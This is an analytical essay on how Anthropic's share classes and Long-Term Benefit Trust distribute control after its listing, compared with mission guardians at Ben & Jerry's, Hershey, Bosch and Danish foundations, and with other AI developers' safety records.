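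### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The amendment added financial results but left the governance structure unchanged (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Trading began on 19 November (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). The shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

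Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Three of them exist only for voting.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The co-founders' company, which has one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
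| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before Class F, according to The Information's August article *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Class F gave the founders control of all three seats that the trust does not fill, including the one that had belonged to preferred shareholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%.

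Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which don't vote on general matters, but they can still pressure Anthropic through the money and computing power they provide. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put Class N shares equal to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price.

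Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If a long pause for safety cut the share price by a fifth, each founder would lose $4 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and a founder who had already done so would lose $800 million. They might accept that loss, since they risked a lot of business by refusing the Pentagon's demands. But the structure now gives most of the general votes to people who would lose a lot of money if caution lowered the share price.

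### If the trust wanted to replace the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through the board, where four of the seven directors could dismiss him. The trust elects four directors, who could outvote the other three if they all agreed.

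One of the trust's four board seats is for a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the company's employees.

Suppose the three directors elected by the founders want to keep Amodei and the trust's three other appointees want to dismiss him. The designated director then has the deciding vote, and Amodei stays if that director sides with the founders' directors. The trustees could try to put someone else in the designated director's seat, but if the committee objected, the trustees would have to win a vote among Amodei's own employees.

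Daniela Amodei, his sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but exempts companies that someone controls, and Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, according to the Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices. She is only one member, though, and the others might side with the trust.

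If the trust did win, Amodei would lose his job but keep his board seat, which the founders fill, and his say over their 50.1%. The staff could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023. One advantage of an employee vote over a walkout is that the trustees would learn where the staff stood before dismissing anyone. But many of the voters would probably own shares, and they would consider the share price as well as the mission.

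### If investors wanted to end the trust

Investors could not end the trust by an ordinary vote. If every Class A shareholder voted to end it and the founders cast their special share against, the investors would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

A large majority of shareholders can change or remove the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this rule a failsafe. The majority required was to rise as the trust gained power. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, until November 2025 shareholders needed either 75% of the voting power or separate majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. Press reports from before the October filing put the later threshold at 85%.

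It has been hard to find where this failsafe is written. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an AI Lab Watch newsletter post, found voting thresholds for changing the trust in an older charter. But loops found no provision in the September 2026 version that let shareholders override the trustees. That charter required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock. The failsafe therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

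Since the listing, which votes count has mattered more than the percentage required. Published accounts of the filing do not make clear whether the 85% threshold still applies or whether the founders' special share counts towards it.

If the threshold still applies and the special share counts, investors can't reach 85% without the founders, because all the Class A votes together come to 49.9%. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The trust would survive if either the founders or just over 30% of Class A votes supported it.

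If only ordinary shares count, investors could end the trust without the founders' special share, but they would have to be almost unanimous. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, so they could block the vote with allies holding a little more than 5%. They would need less support if Amazon's and Google's shares did not count.

### If the founders and the trust disagreed

The founders win a general shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes them, and the trust has no vote. On the board, the trust's directors win by four to three if the designated director stays with them. Selling the company requires both board and shareholder approval, because under Delaware law the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The founders therefore could not sell Anthropic if four directors opposed the sale, nor could the trust sell it without the founders'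 support.

Most disagreements about safety would probably be about something management was already doing, such as training a new model. Management can carry on unless four directors vote to stop it. A deadlock therefore favours the founders, because they run the company.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust, probably referring to the designated seat. "Overrule" is slightly too strong, because the founders and employees cannot nominate anyone to the trust's seats. They can only reject a new designated director or protect the current one. But if the current one agrees with the founders, that protection is enough to give the founders a majority.

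The founders could also disagree among themselves, and their company needs a majority of the continuing founders to agree on how to cast its vote. If they cannot, Lichtenberg explains, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a proposal that won 60% of the Class A votes would win 60% overall. Ordinary shareholders would then decide who fills three seats on the board, though the trust would still fill the other four.

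The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. According to KSL, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time. A hostile investor would therefore need longer to win even the seats that shareholders fill. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should be at its strongest after the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, although he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

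That may be too late if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, because the trust would face them while the founders still have their votes. Rijo reports that in the November amendment, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* set out the sceptical case before the trust had its board majority. Anthropic had said that enough shareholders could overrule the trustees, but it had not said how many or published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could resist investors. After reading the charter, AI Lab Watch's writer still had all of these concerns in some form, but was somewhat reassured to find nothing worse.

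loops found another gap. The charter implies that the trust is a party to a separate Voting Agreement, which was also unpublished in early October and might oblige the trust to appoint particular people. Another critical case, described in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, is that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It includes the complaint that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no visible interest in existential risk.

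The sceptics worried mainly about investors, and the listing has largely resolved that concern. Anthropic's biggest partners hold shares without general votes, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and neither group can choose a majority of the board. The sceptics' doubts about the founders are more justified. The trust has enough formal power to win a dispute with them, but only if it fills all its seats and keeps the loyalty of the one director it cannot freely replace.

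So far, there is modest evidence that the trust influences Anthropic. It chose Hastings as a director, along with Liddell and Narasimhan, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither committee member is an AI specialist. Trustees have also received reports on new models' capabilities and safeguards before release, and the company has consulted them about changes to its scaling policy, which it has since rewritten.

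The trustees also reportedly had a part in the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. This is the most encouraging sign, because a wider release would presumably have brought in more money. But the trustees may have pressed for limits, or they may merely have heard about them and agreed. Anthropic's managers defended the restriction themselves, so the episode does not show what would happen if the trustees wanted a limit and the managers did not.

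The share structure is evidence that the trust may not hold Anthropic to its mission. The board had to approve the charter that gave the founders 50.1% of the votes and the staff a say over one of the trust's seats. The trustees could have filled the empty seat first and asked their four directors to vote against it. Either they agreed with the change or they chose not to fight it. They may have had a good reason to agree, since founders who believe in the mission can protect the trust from investors. But the trustees also accepted the founders as rivals they have no power to remove.

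Slowing down would be expensive even if the trust fully controlled the board. By November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the share sale, enough for nearly three years of such payments. The company could therefore afford to postpone a model for several months, though a pause long enough to drive away customers would be much harder to sustain.

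### Would a guardian be better if investors could remove it?

Fried and Reiter warn that a mission guardian nobody can remove may ruin its company. Fortune (2026) reports that they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust, though they do not think Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and profit. This kill switch gives investors a way out if the trustees become reckless. It also gives the trustees a reason to explain themselves before they do anything drastic, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

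Investors will most want to remove the trust when it is costing them the most, which may also be when it is right. A high voting threshold solves part of this problem. A three-month delay that cost $2 billion would take about 0.13% off the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and nobody could gather 85% of the votes over that. But a decision to stop building more capable models might destroy most of the company's value, and then nearly every investor would want the trust gone. The trust can therefore exercise routine caution without risking the kill switch, but it risks removal over the one decision for which it would be most valuable.

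Investors also seem less worried about their lack of control than Fried and Reiter's argument might suggest. They paid a record $81.3 billion in Anthropic's share sale, according to CBS News, for stock that gives them almost no influence. Many were no doubt buying the company's growth and would have accepted nearly any terms. They might object more to the same terms from a slower-growing developer.

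Fried and Reiter's argument also predates the listing. If the founders' special share counts towards the threshold, investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, and most of the protection that Fried and Reiter liked is gone. The trust would be safe for as long as the founders wanted to keep it. But if it tried to halt the company's main work against their wishes, and the share price collapsed, the founders could join angry investors in voting to remove it. They would need about 70% of the Class A votes, and after such a collapse they might well get them.

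## What happened at other companies controlled by a mission?

Mission guardians have kept control for decades at companies whose missions need profits, such as Hershey, and at companies without outside shareholders, such as Bosch. Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, had a profit-seeking owner and a mission that could cost that owner money. Its guardians lost their main dispute and were then removed from their seats. A frontier developer that takes safety seriously resembles Ben & Jerry's more than Hershey or Bosch.

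The Harvard law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter based their May 2026 warning about guardians on this case. They count only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission that sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

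### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a class of shares with extra votes, which let them pay higher wages and back progressive causes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and agreed to share control to secure the deal.

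Unilever would appoint the chief executive and run finances and operations. An 11-member board would look after the social mission, the brand and the company's charitable giving. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and nobody else could remove them. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand's "essential integrity", but it could not hire or dismiss anyone who ran the business.

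For about two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, though the independent directors considered suing Unilever several times. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. In a lawsuit it later brought, the board said it had objected that the closure would go against the mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. If the board's account is right, that was a real success.

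#### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his licence also covered territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020, after years of pressure from activists, Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. But Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements and keep selling in the rest of the country.

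On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, had opposed including that promise and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect their position.

Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% within days, which took almost $10 billion off its market value. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did some shareholders, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. All this came from a subsidiary that brought in less than 2% of Unilever's revenue, according to 2024 figures reported by RTÉ.

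In June 2022 Unilever overrode the directors, who had tried to end Zinger's licence. It settled his lawsuit by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to run the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks.

#### How the directors lost their seats

The board sued, and in December 2022 Unilever settled. It promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Unilever then rejected the charities Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the first rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements and breaking the settlement. In June 2025 Unilever stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted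 "basic oversight".

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this partly to get rid of Ben & Jerry's independent directors. They may be right, but Ben & Jerry's accounted for only about 14% of the new company's revenue, so Unilever probably had larger reasons too.

Magnum rewrote the subsidiary's bylaws during the spin-off. It applied a nine-year term limit retroactively, which forced out Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight directors had left and only the two linked to the owners remained.

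In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the former directors' lawsuit. He wrote that the merger agreement lists all of the board's powers and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The former directors can still pursue the missed payments on their own behalf and challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

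Days later, the company named three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights, free speech and economic equity, whom Mirza (2026) profiles in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. It also signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) interviewed Cohen, who thinks the appointments were improper, and a company spokesperson, who said they follow the merger agreement. The foundation expects to suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless a court rules in its favour, according to FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*. Cohen has tried to buy the brand back for $1.5 billion to $2 billion, but Magnum says it isn't for sale.

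### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but add that guardians may also do too much. A guardian who sacrifices profit for the mission is doing the job, but they worry that guardians will harm investors and the mission at the same time, which they call "double trouble".

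Their explanation is that nobody can measure how well a guardian serves society, so a company can't reward guardians for good judgement the way it pays managers for higher profits. If the guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can replace them when their judgement is bad. The guardians also change over time. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had sat quietly on its old board, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight Unilever over Israel.

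Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, because Altman returned and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later resigned. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they predict that any company that installs guardians in future will copy Anthropic's kill switch.

#### How much can three companies show?

Two of the three companies had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both arrangements broke down, Ben & Jerry's after 21 years and OpenAI's after nearly five. That is two breakdowns in about 26 combined years, or one every 13 years. With so few cases, a rough 95% range for the true rate runs from one breakdown every four years to one a century. Investors would probably accept one a century, but not one every four years.

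The losses at Unilever are also hard to attribute. The company released disappointing results in the same week as the announcement about Israel, and the press article that Fried and Reiter cite for the 6% fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had other troubles in that period, including a failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The chief executive's departure, which Fried and Reiter also mention, came after that failure and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. The boycott lost Unilever money and caused it a great deal of trouble, but nobody has shown that it cost $10 billion.

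#### Did the directors achieve the opposite of their mission?

Fried and Reiter say the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved "the opposite" of what they intended, because they made permanent the sales they wanted to end. That is a little strong. If the directors had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence and gone on selling. By acting they made the sales harder to stop, but they also won promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported. They did more damage to their mission later, when they lost their seats and the foundation lost its income because of the feud.

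The scholars also think the directors went beyond their mission, which had covered matters such as sustainable farming and charity and was supposed to be "nonpartisan". But the company's articles also referred to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which a director could in good faith read as covering the West Bank. Guardians and owners can disagree about what a mission means even when they have read the same document, and nobody at Ben & Jerry's had a quick way to settle the disagreement.

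#### Too much power or too little?

The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott but could not carry it out. Unilever chose the chief executive, controlled the website and owned the business, so it could change the announcement and later give Zinger the rights. That left the directors with little except publicity and lawsuits. Unilever might have suffered less if its agreement had stated clearly whether the directors had the final say over licences.

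OpenAI's board had the opposite problem in 2023. It had full legal control of the company but not enough support from staff. Neither board could finish what it had started. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A kill switch might make such directors more careful, but it would not give them the information, staff and authority they need to carry out their decisions.

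The Ben & Jerry's directors were also probably never as secure as "self-appointed" implies, since Magnum forced them out by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reasonably reply that the legality of this is still in dispute, and that for more than four years Unilever behaved as if it could not remove them. The lesson for an AI company's guardians is still to check whether anyone else can rewrite the rules on who may serve.

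#### Ice cream and catastrophe

An ice cream company's guardians never had much harm to prevent, but AI guardians might prevent a great deal, which makes some mistakes worth tolerating. Unilever's shares fell by about a fifteenth in July 2021. A mistake that cost a $1.5 trillion company the same proportion of its value would cost its investors $100 billion. One such mistake every 13 years would average about $8 billion a year.

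To be worth this price, guardians would have to cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by about 1.5 percentage points, which would be hard to do. But for a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion of harm, they would need to cut the yearly chance by only 0.015 percentage points. People may therefore disagree about guardians because they disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be.

This calculation assumes that guardians' mistakes cost only money. If their mistakes also make AI less safe, as Fried and Reiter think may have happened at OpenAI, then the worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger the case against bad guardians as well as for good ones. They do not claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians, but they conclude more firmly that investors should be wary of them.

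### Companies where mission control has lasted

Several well-known companies have controlling bodies that investors did not choose, and most of them have had no comparable crisis.

| Company | Who controls it | What the controlling body is for | Outside shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Funding a school | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors | A stable company, medical research and other good causes | Yes |
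| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | Running a business whose profits support the founder's charitable aims | No |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the votes | Keeping the company to its environmental aims | No |
| Mozilla | A nonprofit | An open internet | No |

Hershey and Novo Nordisk have public shareholders, but their guardians also want the company to make money. Hershey's trustees must keep funding a school and its pupils, so they would breach their duty if they let the directors neglect profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to pay for research and humanitarian work. It can meet its first aim, giving the drug company a stable basis for its business, largely by keeping control.

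A trust may still refuse a takeover that other shareholders would welcome, or pick directors for its own convenience. Fried and Reiter acknowledge research showing that the Hershey trust's control has drawbacks of this kind. But these disputes are milder than one over whether to abandon the company's most profitable product.

Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla avoid the conflict in another way. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch but has no votes. A trust holds most of the votes but has no claim on the profits, and the founder's descendants own most of the remaining shares. In 2022, Patagonia's founding family put the company's voting shares in a purpose trust and gave the rest to a nonprofit. If Patagonia's guardians give up profit to protect a forest, the nonprofit gets less money, but no investor has grounds to complain.

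### What do studies of foundation ownership show?

Denmark has enough foundation-controlled companies for statistical study, so the evidence there doesn't depend on individual cases, which are easy to pick to suit an argument. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an otherwise ordinary company and has no owners of its own (Thomsen and Kavadis, *Enterprise Foundations*, 2022). Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) assembled data on 110 Danish firms and found that industrial foundations controlled a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations. Each foundation's board appoints its own members. Nobody outside can remove them, and their pay does not depend on the company's profits.

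Economic theory predicts that such companies will waste money, because nobody in charge gains much from efficiency. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, tested this on accounting data from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996), he was surprised to find that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those owned by individuals or by many small shareholders.

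In later work on outcomes other than profit, Thomsen and his co-authors found that foundation-owned companies kept the same owners for longer, replaced managers less often and borrowed less. They also scored higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies.

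A broader review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), covers research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* is similarly cautious, because so much depends on who sits on the foundation's board.

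#### What the comparisons leave unclear

The Danish results do not prove that foundation ownership makes companies better. Founders create these foundations by donating their companies, which are usually already successful. If 100 companies start up, 20 last 30 years, and the founders of five of those then donate them to foundations, all five will have outlived most of the original 100 before a foundation owned them. Studying only the largest companies creates a similar bias, because it leaves out any foundation-owned company that shrank or failed.

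Selection could also work in the other direction, since a founder with no capable heir may turn to a foundation as a last resort. A project funded by the Carlsberg Foundation was designed to match foundation-owned companies around the world with comparable ones. Matching can account for differences in size or industry, but not easily for whatever led one founder to donate a company and another to sell.

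The research also has a potential conflict of interest, because industrial foundations helped fund it. *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* (Kuhn and Thomsen, 2018) lists nine of them among the project's funders, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and Thomsen's 1996 result came well before the project. The funding therefore seems a poor reason to dismiss the findings, but independent studies would be welcome.

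Even if the results are entirely causal, they concern profit, debt and survival rather than harm to the public. They are good evidence that a board nobody can remove does not always ruin its company. They do not show whether such a board would stop a profitable but dangerous project, because most of these foundations rarely need to. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations, so they are more accountable than guardians in a purely private arrangement.

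#### Evidence on public benefit corporations

Research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) is mostly legal rather than statistical, so no one has a good estimate of how the form affects conduct. PBCs are also hard to compare because each board chooses its own reporting standards. Fried and Reiter cite a 2022 article by lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, who found no case law that dealt specifically with PBCs. Fried and Reiter also cite a paper by the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who doubt that the form moves directors away from maximising shareholder value.

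Better data would still have the same selection problem as in Denmark. Founders who care about the public are more likely to choose the PBC form, so their companies might behave better even if the law made no difference. A more useful study would follow companies that switched form, comparing each with its own earlier conduct and with similar companies that didn't switch.

### Which model could a frontier developer copy?

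Bosch and Patagonia could give up outside shareholders because they already had profitable businesses. A frontier developer needs money long before it can earn enough to cover its costs, and no donor could cover the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has promised to spend. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow little, and if a developer borrowed that much, its lenders would press for repayment much as investors press for returns.

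Anthropic has copied one part of the Bosch model by separating voting rights from rights to profits. But Bosch's profits go mainly to a charity, while Anthropic's belong to investors who expect a return. These investors have as much reason to object as ordinary shareholders do, but less power to do so.

The Hershey model would be much easier to adopt, since a developer could give control to a charity and tell it to raise as much money as possible for good causes. Investors would be comfortable with that, but it would do nothing for safety, because a charity that wants dividends has no reason to stop a profitable release. OpenAI's nonprofit has a large stake that funds its grants, as at Novo Nordisk, but its mission may require it to sacrifice the value of that stake.

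A developer with outside investors can therefore try to narrow the conflict between safety and profit, but it cannot remove the conflict without giving up the point of having guardians. Guardians could leave ordinary business to management but have the final say over a few severe dangers defined in advance, and their own staff to investigate them. Investors would then know roughly what they were risking, and guardians would have less room to pursue unexpected causes.

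Ben & Jerry's had a written list of 11 social priorities, and it still ended up in court over what its directors could do. A developer would also need someone neutral to decide quickly whether a dispute falls within the guardians' powers, because it might have only days to settle one once a model is finished. The arbitrator at Ben & Jerry's took until March 2024 to rule on charities that Mittal had chosen in 2023.

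## Do developers with different structures treat safety differently?

Outside graders rate Anthropic and OpenAI, the two frontier developers with mission guardians, highest on safety, but Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, scores close to OpenAI. All three have weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. Their conduct differed most clearly in February 2026, when Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department and OpenAI did not visibly resist. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's structure influenced its refusal.

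### Do they all follow the market in the end?

Lévesque, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group, compared the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did, and concluded that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to the rising cost of AI, which forces developers to keep raising money. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

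The report claims, in the words of its announcement, *Coming Soon* (2026), that "corporate structure alone" does not force companies to live up to their missions. Three companies are enough to support this, because a single failure disproves a guarantee, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. The report also makes the much bolder claim that companies settle *any* conflict in favour of money, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally delayed a model, and Anthropic lost a government contract over its limits on military use. Lévesque could make the more defensible claim that these sacrifices were small beside the companies' revenue, and that no company has yet given up a large part of its business for safety.

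Even if all three companies follow the market, we do not know what each would have done under a different legal structure. An ordinary corporation in Anthropic's position might have dropped its safety promises sooner, or more of them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these structures guarantee little, but weak evidence that they have no effect.

### Setting safety grades beside legal form

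The most detailed public comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, applying fixed standards but choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall grade.

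Legal structure is one of the four indicators in the governance grade, so comparing it with the overall grade is partly circular. The fourth column therefore leaves out governance and averages the other five letter grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. The last column gives the institute's score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Developer | Legal form in June 2026 | Overall grade (score) | Score without governance | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
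| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | C+ (2.66) | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C (2.28) | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C (2.01) | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ (1.32) | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit company | D− (0.88) | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary for-profit company | D− (0.87) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
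| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | F (0.65) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit company | F (0.47) | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit company | F (0.33) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two companies with mission guardians come first and second even without the governance grade. But OpenAI is only about 0.1 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is 1.5 points ahead of xAI, and a guardian can't explain that gap because both belong to ordinary corporations.

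The Index also measures companies' paperwork better than their behaviour, because many of its indicators concern policies, test reports and other documents that companies choose to publish. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI did not do this time. The institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful and may undervalue a company's safety culture. The Index's evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in in July and the change that gave Anthropic's founders a majority of the general shareholder votes.

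### How the leading companies behaved

The mission-controlled companies stand out less in the Index reviewers' comments on conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if rivals lack similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the companies did this as their models grew more powerful, when the pledges would have started to matter.

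The same four companies all reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. On both questions, the two companies with guardians moved in the same direction as the two without, much as Lévesque would predict.

The developers differ more on lobbying. Reviewers thought Anthropic had generally supported AI safety laws, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more hostile to them. OpenAI, for instance, opposed California's SB 53. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not followed their own whistleblowing policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

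If having a guardian were the main influence on conduct, OpenAI should resemble Anthropic more than it resembles Google, but it doesn't on lobbying and whistleblowing. A supporter of guardians could reply that the two designs differ, since Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the business and OpenAI's nonprofit has a very large one. That might be right, but then only one company has each design.

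### Developers without mission guardians

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no guardian because its owner, Google, refused to allow one. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, possibly of a kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

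DeepMind's history makes it a useful comparison because it partly avoids the selection problem that affects studies of benefit corporations. Its founders wanted a special legal structure and did not get it, yet DeepMind scores almost as well as OpenAI. Leaders who care about safety can apparently produce much of the testing, research and documentation that counts towards the Index score, even without special legal protection.

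DeepMind has less influence over its parent company, Google. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says in public about safety and how Google behaves in politics. The institute could not identify any body inside Google that could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

#### Meta

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 Index. It tested its models more, published a fuller safety framework and, after a change of leadership, began to engage with the risks of advanced AI. Meta is an ordinary corporation, so new managers can evidently improve a company's safety work without changing its legal form, though the next managers could undo the improvement just as easily. Meta's framework leaves the decision to release a model with management and gives the board no power over it.

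#### xAI

xAI tried a mission-oriented legal form and gave it up. The Future of Life Institute (2026) traces its history. Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit, and a month later became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on the governance of AI startups, attribute xAI's structure to concerns about AI safety, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

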